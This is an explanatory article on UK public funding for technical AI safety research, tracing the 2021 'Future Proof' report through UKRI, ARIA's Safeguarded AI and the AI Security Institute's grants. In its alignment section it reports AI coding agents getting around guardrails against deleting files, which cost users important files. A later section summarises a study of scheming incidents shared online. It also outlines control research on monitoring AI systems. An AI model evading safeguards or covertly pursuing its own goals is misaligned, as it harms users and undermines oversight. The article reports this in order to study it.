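# Public funding for technical AI safety research in the United Kingdom

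## What the 2021 "Future Proof" report asked the government to fund

*Future Proof*, a 2021 report from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), urged ministers to put more public money into technical AI safety research, which is scientific and engineering work on making artificial intelligence (AI) systems behave safely. CLTR is a British think tank on extreme risks, and Toby Ord, Angus Mercer and colleagues wrote the report. Technical safety researchers train models, attack them, inspect their inner workings and measure how they fail, while work on AI law, ethics or policy deals with the rules and institutions around the technology. A central part of the field is alignment, the effort to get AI systems to pursue what their designers and users intend. The British government pays for some of this research, most visibly through the AI Safety Institute (AISI), which it founded in 2023 and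 renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

In 2021 most of the money for technical AI safety research came from companies and private donors. DeepMind in London and OpenAI in San Francisco employed safety teams, and the American foundation Open Philanthropy was the largest donor to university groups and charities. Ord and colleagues credited the Turing AI Fellowships, a British public scheme for individual researchers, with enabling more work on safety and robustness, but judged that Britain was spending very little on the full range of risks that worried safety researchers.

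UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) is the main distributor of public research grants in Britain. It gets its budget from a government department and brings together seven research councils, each responsible for a group of disciplines. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council covers computer science. The councils invite applications, panels of other researchers rank them, and the money goes to the winners' universities. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) instead gives individual programme directors a budget and wide freedom to choose a technical goal and the teams to pursue it.

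A government department can also spend from its own budget, either by hiring scientists or by making grants to people outside government (external grants). Headlines about "AI safety funding" often don't distinguish between the two. The AI Security Institute says it has £66 million a year in funding and more than 100 technical staff, so a good part of that money presumably pays for research inside government. In October 2026, the government promised the institute a further £120 million, as Hürriyet Daily News reported in *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Later decisions about grants will determine how much of the new money goes to researchers in universities, companies and charities.

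### The authors and the moment

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience is based in Whitehall, London's government district, and defines extreme risks as high-impact threats with global reach. It concentrates on AI and biological threats and does not currently focus on nuclear weapons or extreme climate change. Its thinking draws partly on effective altruism, a movement whose members look for problems that are important, neglected and tractable, which can include underfunded research fields.

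*Future Proof* had three lead authors. Toby Ord was a senior research fellow at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. In his book *The Precipice*, he put the chance of an existential catastrophe, which he defined as human extinction or the permanent destruction of humanity's potential, at one in six over the next hundred years. Angus Mercer, CLTR's chief executive, had been a policy adviser at the Department for International Development, and Sophie Dannreuther, its director, had been a strategy consultant in the Cabinet Office. Specialists contributed the individual chapters, and Haydn Belfield, a research associate and project manager at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, contributed the one on research funding.

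"Future Proof" came out on 2 June 2021, as Britain was emerging from Covid-19 and before a Spending Review, in which the Treasury sets departments' budgets for several years. The report compared the cost of the pandemic, more than £300 billion in 2020 alone, with preparations that Ord and colleagues thought the government could buy for tens of millions. It proposed actions for the following twelve months and gave annual costs where possible, in a form that a Treasury official could use.

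### A compute fund and a larger research budget

Belfield's chapter contains four recommendations, of which two concern AI. (The others ask for research on biosecurity and on forecasting.)

The first proposal was for a pool of compute, the specialised chips and machine time that researchers need to train and study AI models. Ord and colleagues estimated its cost at about £35 million a year. Access would be free according to the recommendation's heading, but free or subsidised according to the text below it, which calls the scheme a "compute fund". It would be open to researchers working on socially beneficial applications of AI or on AI safety, security and alignment. They argued that many recent advances in machine learning had depended on computing budgets far beyond the reach of universities and civil society, and that this had skewed research towards short-term aims. In the United States,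 Congress had already provided for a task force to investigate a national compute resource for researchers.

£35 million was by far the largest figure in the report. All the other recommendations with an annual price, from a government Chief Risk Officer to a new safety authority for defence software, add up to roughly £18 million. The £35 million fund was meant to support medical research, decarbonisation, open-source alternatives to commercial models, and the auditing of company and government systems, as well as AI safety research. The safety research included work on privacy, accountability and fairness along with technical robustness. The chapter does not divide the money between these uses or name a body to run the fund.

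The second request was for more money for technical AI safety research. Ord and colleagues "strongly" recommended an increase but named no sum, which makes the recommendation hard to grade in hindsight. Later spending on public computing can be compared with the proposed £35 million a year, with some allowance for what that fund was supposed to cover. For safety research, strictly speaking, any increase would meet the request.

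### The four areas of research

What the authors did specify was the content. They wanted funding for four broad areas of work.

**Alignment** research looks for training procedures and objectives that lead an AI system to learn what its designers want. If designers specify the goal wrongly, a very capable system may take harmful actions in pursuing it. *Scheming in the wild* (Tommy Shaffer Shane, Simon Mylius and Hamish Hobbs, 2026), a later CLTR paper, describes a small real case. AI coding agents got around guardrails meant to stop them deleting files, because deletion helped them finish the task. The users, who wanted their files kept as well as the task finished, lost important files.

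A **robust** system keeps working as intended on inputs unlike its training data, including inputs designed to fool it. For example, a self-driving car that learned to recognise stop signs from photographs of clean signs in good weather might miss a sign covered in snow, which is an unfamiliar input. It might also misread a stop sign as a speed limit because of a sticker placed there to deceive it, which is an adversarial input. In either case, the car could drive through the junction even if its goal is exactly right.

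**Interpretability** research aims to inspect a system's internal workings well enough to know why, and when, to trust it. For example, a model might detect pneumonia in chest X-rays accurately, but if the sickest patients all went to one hospital, it may have learned to recognise that hospital's scanner instead of diseased lungs. Accuracy scores from the same hospitals would not reveal the problem. A researcher who could see which features of the image determined the model's answer might catch it before the model moved to a new hospital and failed.

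**Assurance of deep learning systems.** Most modern AI is built with deep learning, which trains a many-layered network by adjusting millions or billions of numerical weights. Assurance means having good evidence that such a system is safe. Engineers who certify an aircraft's braking software can check the code line by line against a written specification. A neural network's weights can't be checked this way, because no programmer wrote them and no single weight corresponds to a rule. Ord and colleagues concluded that traditional high-assurance methods typically do not work for deep learning, and that researchers would have to develop new ones.

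The list leans towards technical research. It omits fairness, privacy and accountability, which the compute recommendation includes under safety. A grant for research on discriminatory hiring software, for example, could therefore fall within the compute recommendation but outside this list.

### The channels, and UKRI's place behind them

Ord and colleagues suggested that the research money could go through the Alan Turing Institute, ARIA, or the new autonomous systems research hub at Southampton University. They did not list UKRI among these options.

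UKRI backed two of the three bodies through which "Future Proof" suggested funding AI safety research. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, which is part of UKRI, was the main public funder of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. The Southampton hub was part of UKRI's programme on trustworthy autonomous systems. Ministers intended the third body, ARIA, to operate independently of UKRI. The government had announced it with a budget of £800 million, but in June 2021 Parliament was still considering the bill to create it. Summarising the recommendation as "fund AI safety through UKRI" therefore describes how two of the suggested routes worked in practice but leaves out ARIA.

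### The reasons, and a fairly good mark for the government

One reason, according to Ord and colleagues, was that total funding for AI safety was significantly smaller than private investment in making AI more capable. They gave no figure for either in the text and referred readers to a tally by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. On the day the report was published, Belfield and Tildy Stokes, a consultant to CLTR, made the wider case in *Boosting R&D spending on extreme risks will make Britain safer*, a comment piece from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. They cited Ord's estimate that the world spent on the order of $100 million on reducing existential risk, less than "our yearly spending on ice cream". That estimate covers every existential risk, including pandemics, so it does not show how much AI safety researchers received.

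Belfield and Stokes also cited the danger of unsafe systems, pointing to AI that already traded on financial markets and might soon run the electricity grid, drive cars or kill military targets. They argued that a country has to pay for the science before the emergency, citing the Oxford vaccine, which rested on decades of research supported by UKRI. Their piece repeats the call for alignment and interpretability research but omits the compute fund, the only AI item in the research chapter with a price.

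"Future Proof" also predicted that expertise in safety would become a commercial advantage for Britain as states and companies looked to acquire safe and beneficial AI systems. This argument could appeal to a Treasury official who had no interest in existential risk, and it fitted the government's stated wish to be a "science and tech superpower" by 2030. The chapter offers no evidence for its forecast of what buyers would want.

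"Future Proof" also rated how much attention the government was already giving each subject. Green meant an extensive focus, amber some but limited focus, and red almost complete neglect. Research on extreme risks received green/amber, the best mark in the report, while AI policy received amber and biosecurity amber/red. Research on extreme risks got this mark, despite being described as "significantly underfunded", because the mark reflects British science in general rather than technical AI safety research in particular. The report mentions the country's academic strengths, the plan for ARIA and a commitment to raise national research spending to 2.4 per cent of GDP by 2027.

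### CLTR's advice after 2021

Research funding soon stopped being central to CLTR's published advice. In February 2022, eight months after the report, *Extreme Risks and The UK National Resilience Strategy* (Ord, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Mercer, 2022) mainly proposed a new structure for risk management in government, headed by a Chief Risk Officer or someone similar. On AI, it recommended better tracking of progress and more technical experts in the civil service. The paper, which the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk also published, mentions research policy only in a reference back to *Future Proof*.

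The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee then held an inquiry into the governance of AI. Jess Whittlestone, a contributor to the AI chapter of *Future Proof* and by then CLTR's head of AI policy, co-wrote a submission. CLTR's summary, *Governance of Artificial Intelligence (AI) inquiry*, gives its three main recommendations: institutions that can support regulators with expertise and spot gaps, regulation that anticipates extreme risks across sectors, and international cooperation. The call for research funding came instead from Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at Southampton, and was again based on competitiveness, with no particular tie to safety. She gave evidence in February 2023 on the need for "sovereign capabilities" in AI, and Research Professional News, in *"Auditing" approach for real-time regulation of AI could ensure ethical development*, reported the warning to MPs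 that Britain could fall behind without investment in university research.

By 2025 CLTR had turned its attention to emergencies. That September it published a report on Britain's readiness for AI security incidents, and the lawyer Tom Whittaker, in *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, highlighted its finding that the government lacked the powers to intervene in a crisis. An undated profile by Founders Pledge, *Centre for Long-Term Resilience*, lists policy changes that the think tank thought it had influenced. These are safety measures in the Ministry of Defence's AI strategy, the refreshed biosecurity strategy, and a longer time horizon for the National Security Risk Assessment, the government's confidential ranking of threats. The list does not include public funding for AI safety research, although Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on charitable giving, was making a case for donating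 to CLTR and had good reason to credit it generously. The profile therefore doesn't support the claim that CLTR influenced research budgets, but it is only weak evidence against it, because the list is a selection and CLTR also advises officials in private.

Jade Leung, who also contributed to the AI chapter of *Future Proof* but did not write it, sat on CLTR's board in 2021 while working at OpenAI. The Cabinet Office, in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), credits her with a leading role in establishing AISI and building up its technical research. Her career shows that people who shared the report's concerns later held influential posts, but it is not evidence that ministers founded AISI, or gave it money for grants, because of a recommendation in that chapter.

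CLTR called for research spending again in 2026, this time drawing on its own research. For *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane and colleagues searched X for screenshots and shared links of conversations with AI systems that showed signs of scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, or related behaviour such as ignoring direct instructions. They identified 698 separate incidents in more than 183,000 transcripts from October 2025 to March 2026. The monthly number of incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period, while posts discussing scheming rose only 1.7-fold, which suggests that increased discussion does not account for the whole rise. Growing use of AI agents might account for a good deal of it, and a count of what people choose to post cannot yield a rate per user. The paper's summary ends by calling for further investment in this kind of monitoring, a much narrower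 request than the general increase for alignment, robustness, interpretability and assurance that CLTR had wanted in 2021.

Monitoring did later receive some public money. *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), an automatically generated OECD news summary, reports that AISI funds CLTR's Loss of Control Observatory, which tracks such incidents. The summary does not name the funding scheme. This funding gives CLTR a financial interest in the budget it comments on.

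## Money through UKRI, the Turing Institute, ARIA and public computing

The UK Government's *National AI Strategy* (2021), published three months after *Future Proof*, set out a ten-year plan for AI. Most of it concerned skills, data, investment and the spread of AI through the economy. In a short passage near the end, the government said it took seriously the long-term risk of "non-aligned" artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI that could match people at most intellectual work.

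Most of the promises accompanying this passage concerned monitoring and assessment. The Office for AI, a small policy team, would coordinate work on long-term risks across departments and assess the government's technical expertise. Officials would also set up horizon scanning and consult leading researchers about catastrophic risks. The only research spending was through a planned National AI Research and Innovation Programme at UKRI, whose "emphasis on AI theory will support safety". That theory included low-power AI, reasoning and the mathematical foundations of the field, all of which a laboratory could study without examining how AI systems fail.

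The UK Government acknowledged a growing gap in compute between large companies and researchers, and promised a study of the country's computing needs but no machine time. The strategy also lists the main items in more than £2.3 billion of government investment in AI since 2014. These include £250 million for an AI laboratory in the National Health Service, £250 million for connected and self-driving vehicles and £46 million for the Turing AI Fellowships. None of the listed items is labelled as safety research.

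Ord and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directed the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, welcomed the strategy in a joint statement. They counted AI safety research and more compute for academics among the government's "important commitments", which was a generous reading, and said that ministers had to fund them in the coming Spending Review. That October the Treasury raised planned public spending on research to £20 billion a year by 2024–25 but announced no fund for AI safety research, so any new money for it would have to come from the budgets of the bodies that *Future Proof* had named.

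### UKRI and the Turing Institute

UKRI was already funding the Southampton hub when CLTR recommended it. The hub led Trustworthy Autonomous Systems, a £33 million programme that began in 2020 and studied machines such as drones and driverless cars. Some of its research groups worked on verification, resilience and security, which are close to the robustness and assurance research that *Future Proof* recommended. Others worked on trust, responsibility and regulation, which mostly concern how people and institutions should deal with the machines.

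Its successor, Responsible AI UK, started in 2023 with £31 million and is also led from Southampton. In 2024 it chose three large projects. One tests the limits of language models in medicine and law, another builds tools that let people without technical training audit AI systems, and the third studies the use of AI in policing and the courts. The first involves a lot of technical measurement, while the third involves very little. UKRI has not published a split between technical and social research for either programme, so together they spent at most their combined £64 million on technical safety, and probably much less.

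Both programmes were small beside UKRI's other spending on AI. UKRI's 2021 review, *Transforming our world with AI*, put the funder's existing AI portfolio at more than £1 billion. Of this, £530 million was for people and skills, £135 million for research and innovation, and £410 million for strategic investments that used or supported AI. The review aims for "responsible and trustworthy" AI but gives no figure for spending on safety.

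A much larger sum followed on 19 February 2026, when UKRI published its first AI strategy. UKRI committed £1.6 billion to AI over the four years from 2026 to 2030, making it the funder's biggest single area of investment, according to the UK Government's launch press release, *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*. The total includes work UKRI will do for the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and the government warned that this part could change. The press release also mentions up to £137 million for using AI in scientific discovery, starting with new drugs, but ministers had already announced that money in November 2025.

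The strategy has six priorities: new technology, AI in research, skills, adoption by business, responsible and trustworthy AI, and data and infrastructure. Technical safety research comes under responsible and trustworthy AI, where UKRI promises to support work on "assurance, safety, explainability, bias mitigation" alongside social measures. Some of the work under new technology could also count, because that priority includes explainable AI and systems that keep a person in control. Alignment appears once, in the foreword, among the issues that UKRI will need to understand, along with environmental impact and malicious use.

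UKRI has not said how it will divide the £1.6 billion between the six priorities, or how much will go to safety. One per cent of the total is £16 million, and even 4 per cent would equal the whole cost of the two Southampton programmes. The strategy promises a delivery plan, which could show how much safety will receive if it gives budgets by subject.

The Alan Turing Institute is harder still to assess. In 2024 the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council awarded it £100 million over five years as core funding for work on health, the environment, defence and security, but set none of it aside for technical safety research. The institute has done some safety work in a broad sense. For example, it wrote the government's 2019 guidance on AI ethics and safety in the public sector, and in 2021 the government asked it to update the guidance. Such guidance helps officials use AI responsibly,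 but it isn't research into making AI systems safer. In 2025 ministers pressed the institute to concentrate on defence and national security.

### How Safeguarded AI is meant to work

ARIA is the newest of the three routes that *Future Proof* suggested, and its Safeguarded AI programme is the clearest example of what the report had asked for. The programme has a budget of £59 million, according to both ARIA and the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). David Dalrymple, a software engineer, designed the programme and published its plan, or "thesis", in early 2024. Work began in mid-2024 and is due to finish at the end of 2027.

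Developers usually check whether an AI system is safe by testing it on many cases and measuring how often it fails. Dalrymple wanted something closer to the certificate an engineer might give for a bridge. The method has three parts and could be used, for example, on an AI system that balances supply and demand on an electricity grid.

First, people write a **world model**, a mathematical description of how the grid behaves. It has to cover smooth changes such as rising demand, sudden ones such as a switch opening, and random ones such as a drop in the wind. It also has to allow for events whose probability nobody knows.

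They then write a **safety specification**, which defines acceptable behaviour in the model. It might require that the AI system add no more than a one-in-a-thousand chance of a blackout, compared with leaving the grid alone.

Finally, the AI system has to supply a **proof certificate** along with its proposed way of running the grid. The certificate is a mathematical object showing that the proposal meets the specification in every situation that the model allows. A small, trusted program checks the certificate and rejects it if it is wrong, so nobody has to trust the AI system that produced it.

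One family of certificates that ARIA is funding, called supermartingales, shows how this can work. The AI system looks for a function *V* that gives every possible state of the grid a number, never below zero. The function has to satisfy two conditions:

- *V* is at least 1 in every unsafe state.
- From any safe state, the average value of *V* one step later is no higher than its value now.

The chance of ever reaching an unsafe state is therefore at most *V*(start), the value of *V* in the grid's initial state. Suppose the clock stops when the grid first becomes unsafe. If that happens with probability *p*, the average value of *V* when the clock stops is at least *p* × 1. But the average can't have risen above *V*(start), so *p* can't either. If *V*(start) is 0.001, the risk is at most one in a thousand. Finding such a function for a complicated system may be very hard, but a neural network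 can do the searching, and checking the two conditions is much less work.

The guarantee is only as good as the model and the specification. If the model leaves out a type of equipment failure, the proof doesn't cover it. Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, accepts that trust ultimately rests on these human choices. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026, she proposes tools for auditing them and a monitor that compares the real system with the model during operation. A simpler backup controller could then take over if something went wrong.

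This is technical AI safety research in the sense that *Future Proof* used, and it fits best under the assurance of deep learning. It tries to make an AI system's goals matter less, rather than to improve them, by letting through only actions that come with a valid proof. Dalrymple's original plan called the system that would do this a "gatekeeper".

### Awards and a change of direction

ARIA spent the first part of the money on 22 theory projects to develop mathematical languages in which people and AI systems could write models, specifications and certificates. Most are at British universities, including Edinburgh, York, Oxford and Birmingham, but ARIA's list of awards, *Safeguarded AI*, also includes teams in Pisa and Tallinn, a private company and two independent researchers. At least seven had closed by September 2026, according to ARIA's *Funded projects*.

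In April 2025 nine further teams, two of them led from Oxford, began to look for practical uses. One of the nine, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains to find out where guaranteed AI planning might help deliver drugs on time.

The largest award was to be £18 million for a non-profit organisation that would train AI systems to use the new mathematical tools. ARIA paid a handful of teams to prepare bids by 1 October 2025, but then cancelled the competition. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that commercial models had improved faster than he expected and that many of the skills he had planned to pay for would probably soon "come online" anyway. He had thought it more likely than not that he would reject every bid. When he told colleagues this, ARIA's chief technology officer suggested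 stopping the competition immediately, and the chief executive agreed.

It is hard to imagine a research council moving that fast, because panels and published criteria bind it to its call. The speed kept £18 million from going to work that Dalrymple had lost confidence in, but teams had spent months on proposals for a grant that no longer existed.

In 2026 Dalrymple became the programme's technical advisor, and Ammann, who had helped to run it from the start, took over as director. ARIA also moved the £18 million into the mathematical tools and dropped a second round of funding for uses such as energy and medicine, though the nine existing teams could finish their work. Ammann attributed the new plan to the pace of AI progress and the fading prospect of a timely international agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind gatekeepers. The programme would instead try to make society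 more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

The new projects use AI to write software that comes with a mathematical proof of its security. About a decade ago, an American military research programme showed that software with such proofs could withstand determined attacks, even on a helicopter with people aboard. The proofs took a lot of expert work, which AI systems might greatly reduce. Kathleen Fisher, who led that programme, is now ARIA's chief executive.

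By October 2026 ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects, according to the programme's main page, *Safeguarded AI*. Its call for proposals had offered £2.5 million to £3.5 million to each team building software and £2 million to £3 million to a team attacking the results, as shown in *ARIA*, a funding notice from Innovate UK Business Connect. If the awards stayed within those ranges, the eight projects cost roughly £20 million to £28 million, or a third to a half of the programme's budget. A rolling call for more teams was still open in December.

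Some of this work, such as containing AI agents, is clearly AI safety research. Protecting the code on millions of Android phones is software security, even if it is being done now because AI has made attackers more capable. The £59 million that ARIA has committed to Safeguarded AI therefore overstates its spending on the safety of AI systems themselves.

### Public computing

Public spending on compute is well above the £35 million a year that *Future Proof* requested. In November 2023 ministers raised the budget of the AI Research Resource, a new national network of computers for AI research, from £100 million to £300 million. Its largest machine, Isambard-AI at Bristol, cost £225 million, or £45 million a year over an assumed working life of five years. It opened fully in July 2025 with more than 5,400 Nvidia chips.

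The second machine, Dawn, is at Cambridge. In January 2026 the government announced £36 million to upgrade it, slightly more than *Future Proof* had proposed for one year of the compute fund. A further £1 billion is meant to expand the network twentyfold by 2030, and UKRI is responsible for delivering much of that expansion.

Researchers apply for time on these machines and don't pay for it, so the network meets the report's request for free access. But it helps safety research much less than the sums suggest. AISI has had priority access from the beginning, as did the Frontier AI Taskforce before it, but this serves government scientists. The government has not announced a reserved share for safety researchers at universities. They compete with all other applicants, including start-ups and the healthcare and environmental modelling teams that the government highlighted when describing the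 Dawn upgrade. The fund proposed in 2021 was not for safety alone either.

Compute set aside specifically for safety research has come from a company rather than from public funds. According to Radar Digital's *Nvidia announces US$ 250 million for AI safety in the UK*, the chipmaker pledged computing worth $250 million over five years to AI safety research in Britain in October 2026, with Oxford, University College London and Imperial College among the beneficiaries. That is $50 million a year, about the size of the fund proposed in 2021, and all of it is for safety. Nvidia had not yet said how it would divide the computing between laboratories.

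### Did *Future Proof* cause any of this?

Supporters of *Future Proof* have claimed that it influenced policy at the highest levels, usually citing the passage on artificial general intelligence in the National AI Strategy. The report had asked the government to track progress in AI more closely and to bring in more technical experts, and the strategy addressed both subjects three months later. But worries about advanced AI were common among British researchers by then, and officials could have heard them from many people.

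In the strategy's acknowledgements, the UK Government credits the AI Council, a group of outside advisers, with a central role in gathering the evidence, and mentions a survey that the council ran with the Turing Institute. It does not thank CLTR. The council had called for a national strategy in January 2021, five months before *Future Proof*, and a University of Birmingham news article traces the idea back to a 2017 report on the British AI industry. On compute, the strategy cites the government's own study of large-scale computing.

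The case that *Future Proof* led to UKRI's funding is weaker still. Trustworthy Autonomous Systems began before the report was published, so it can't have been a result, and Responsible AI UK grew out of that programme and was led by the same university. The Turing Institute had received core funding since 2015.

The connection through people is firmer than the one through documents, but Jade Leung's role in building AISI is relevant to that institute's research and grants, not to the money that went through UKRI or ARIA. In their September 2021 statement on the strategy, Ord and Ó hÉigeartaigh offered to help the government, but the strategy had already been published, so the offer is not evidence that they influenced it.

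Nothing on the public record ties ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme to *Future Proof* except that the report named ARIA as a route for the money and ARIA later funded exactly this kind of research. That sequence makes ARIA the most tempting case for crediting the report. However, ARIA leaves the choice of subject to its programme directors, and it says Dalrymple spent five years working out the idea behind Safeguarded AI. *Future Proof* is not among the 17 works that Ammann lists as further reading, but its absence means little because nearly all of them are technical.

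## The AI Security Institute's grant programmes

AISI, which runs the government's grant schemes for AI safety, began as a taskforce. In April 2023, Rishi Sunak's government set aside £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, named after the large, general-purpose systems behind chatbots and modelled on the group that had bought Britain's Covid-19 vaccines. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had warned against a race to build extremely capable AI, became chair in June. The government renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November, around the time of the Bletchley Park summit on AI safety.

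*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that the institute's own scientists test new models before companies release them and have found dozens of vulnerabilities. Companies choose whether to give the scientists access, because AISI has no legal power to demand it.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which then housed AISI, announced the name change on 14 February 2025. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* treated AISI's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory as a sign that the government was turning towards defence and national security.

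That June's Spending Review gave AISI £240 million, as Civil Service World reported in *Spending Review*. DSIT's *Research and Development (R&D) plans to 2029/2030* allocated AISI £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30. That was about 9 per cent less than the £66 million for 2025/26, with no increase over the four years, even for inflation. AISI's grants presumably have to come out of the same budget as its salaries.

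### Systemic Safety Grants

AISI's first grant scheme funded research on systemic AI safety, which covers the risks that arise when people use AI across society, for instance in hospitals, markets or power grids. Such risks can exist even if every system works as designed. For example, if twenty banks used the same model to decide when to sell shares, one piece of bad news could make them all sell at once and turn a small fall into a crash. Even if each bank had tested its own system thoroughly, those tests would probably not have revealed this risk.

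Ministers announced the scheme at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, with a budget of £8.5 million and UKRI as a partner. The AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Grants* page lists the scheme's aims. Researchers would study how AI systems interact with their social, economic and technical surroundings, and develop methods for keeping those systems safe and predictable at scale. AISI also wanted them to work with policymakers and companies.

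The first call, in October 2024, offered £4 million in grants of up to £200,000. AISI chose 20 projects, so the grants totalled at most £4 million of the £8.5 million announced in Seoul. The government had said that the rest would follow in later phases. A tally of money awarded should include the other £4.5 million only if there is evidence that AISI paid it out.

Some systemic research is also outside technical AI safety. A study of how nurses respond to AI advice, for example, would be closer to social science, while a simulation of how trading models affect one another would count as technical work.

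### The Challenge Fund

The UK government opened the Challenge Fund on 5 March 2025, less than three weeks after announcing AISI's new name. It offered £5 million for research on threats such as AI misuse and the failure of critical systems. Raywood's *Government Offers AI Development Research Fund* reports that the fund would also support controls that let people monitor AI systems and intervene while the systems operate autonomously. This work is closer to what *Future Proof* proposed than much of the systemic programme is.

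Universities and non-profit organisations anywhere in the world could apply for between £50,000 and £200,000. The £5 million budget was enough for 25 projects at the maximum grant or 100 at the minimum. Like the £8.5 million, it was the amount on offer, so it is only an upper limit on the total awarded.

Applicants first sent a short expression of interest. If AISI liked it, an AISI researcher, called a research sponsor, helped them develop a full proposal over about two weeks. AISI aimed to decide within another four weeks, so a successful applicant could have an answer about ten weeks after first applying, often much sooner than from a research council.

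The AI Security Institute (AISI) paid its grantees monthly in arrears, after they had reported on agreed milestones. A large university can easily pay a researcher's salary for a month before claiming it back, but a small non-profit may struggle to. AISI said it would consider a single advance payment in exceptional circumstances.

The Challenge Fund also had an explicit test of additionality. AISI asked applicants for work that "would not otherwise occur without this funding". The test is hard to enforce because applicants have a reason to say they need the money, but it gives assessors grounds for turning down a well-funded laboratory that would do the work anyway.

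### The Alignment Project

AISI launched the Alignment Project, the largest of the three schemes, on 30 July 2025 with partners from several countries. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* put its initial funding at over £15 million, three times the size of the Challenge Fund. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and companies could apply as well as universities and non-profits. The project comes closer than any other government spending to the alignment research that *Future Proof* called for.

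The AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* sets researchers two problems. One is to stop AI systems from taking dangerous actions even when they try to, which researchers usually call control. For example, a company might have a weaker but trusted model check all the code that a stronger model writes before anyone runs it. The other is to design systems that don't attempt dangerous actions. AISI hopes to attract people who have never worked on AI, so it breaks these problems into questions for particular disciplines, ordered roughly from theory to experiment.

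Three of the funded projects, which AISI described when it announced the awards in February 2026, give an idea of the range.

Scientist AI is a project of LawZero, a non-profit founded by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Language models learn from web pages that mix facts with opinions, jokes and lies. LawZero wants its system to keep track of where each piece of text came from and how far to trust it. The system might then learn from a post calling a vaccine dangerous that somebody made the claim, without treating the claim as true. LawZero hopes this will also make the system less likely to pick up bad habits from human conversation.

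One of the system's two main components proposes hypotheses and the other checks them. They communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the exchange. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, so it should judge claims without pursuing goals of its own. A system with no goals has less reason to deceive anyone. The exchange is useful only if it reflects how the components reach their conclusions, which the project will have to establish.

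Bengio also sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board, though the selection process AISI published for applicants gives the board no role in choosing grants.

**Mechanism and information design** is a branch of economics that studies rules and incentives. For example, an auctioneer can choose the rules of a sale so that bidders do best by bidding what they think an item is worth. Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and their colleagues want to find similar rules for AI systems. They are studying how a system adapts to its user's preferences over time and what its designers should let it remember.

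An accountant who has just passed an audit may relax, knowing that the next one is a year away. An employer can't erase that memory, but a company can make an AI system forget every previous check, so that it never knows when the last one took place. Bergemann and Morris's project is meant to provide a general theory of when this kind of forgetting makes a system safer and how much it reduces the system's usefulness.

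The third project, from Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford, is about **predictable training**. Many different settings of a network's weights can give equally low error. One might produce a system that does what its designers want, and another a system that only appears to. It is hard to predict which one today's training methods will find.

Silverstein and her colleague G. Bruno De Luca developed an alternative called Energy Conserving Descent. It treats the weights as the position of a ball rolling over a landscape, where low ground means low error. Ordinary methods behave as if there were friction, so the ball slows down and settles in a valley. Their method has no friction, so the ball's total energy stays the same. If the ball's path is chaotic enough to explore the whole landscape, physicists can calculate how likely the ball is to be in each region.

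The Stanford group will test the method on larger models and see whether a change to the attention blocks, the parts of a language model that relate words to one another, speeds up training. It will also try to steer training towards aligned solutions. This is the difficult step, because knowing the odds of training ending up in each region helps only if researchers can tell which regions contain aligned systems.

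Grantees must give AISI a final report when their work ends. As of December 2026, most projects had probably been running for less than a year, so these descriptions cover plans rather than findings.

### How AISI chose the projects

The AI Security Institute (AISI) received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about 7 per cent of all applications. The successful applicants came from eight countries.

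At the first stage, applicants had up to 500 words to describe the problem, another 500 for the expected results and timetable, and 200 for the budget. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lists five criteria: relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the strength of the team. Unlike the Challenge Fund, it has no separate test of additionality. The schedule allowed one week between the closing date and the shortlist, which is very little time to assess more than 800 applications in fields as far apart as economics and learning theory.

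Shortlisted teams had four weeks to develop their proposals with a research sponsor. Expert reviewers and a panel independent of the sponsors then assessed the proposals. Each partner in the scheme could also score applications by its own criteria, so a project might appeal to one funder and not to another. AISI had planned to tell applicants the outcome in November 2025, and ministers announced the awards the following February at the AI Impact Summit in India.

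### Whose money it is

By the time of the awards, the Alignment Project had grown to £27 million, which would average £450,000 across 60 projects. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. That is about a fifth of the total and nearly half of the £12 million added since the scheme's launch.

Only three of the 16 funders are British public bodies: AISI itself, UKRI and ARIA. Four are companies, namely OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. The Canadian and Australian governments contribute through their own AI safety institutes. The other funders, such as Schmidt Sciences and Halcyon Futures, are mostly charities and private investors.

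The government's announcements do not give the share of the scheme's £27 million that came from British taxpayers, but it was less than about £21 million, because OpenAI contributed £5.6 million and other companies, charities and governments also paid part of the total. The British share was probably below £15 million. Six funders joined between the launch and the awards, none of them a British public body. If they supplied all of the £12 million added in that period, British public money was only part of the original £15 million, which also included contributions from Canada, Anthropic and others.

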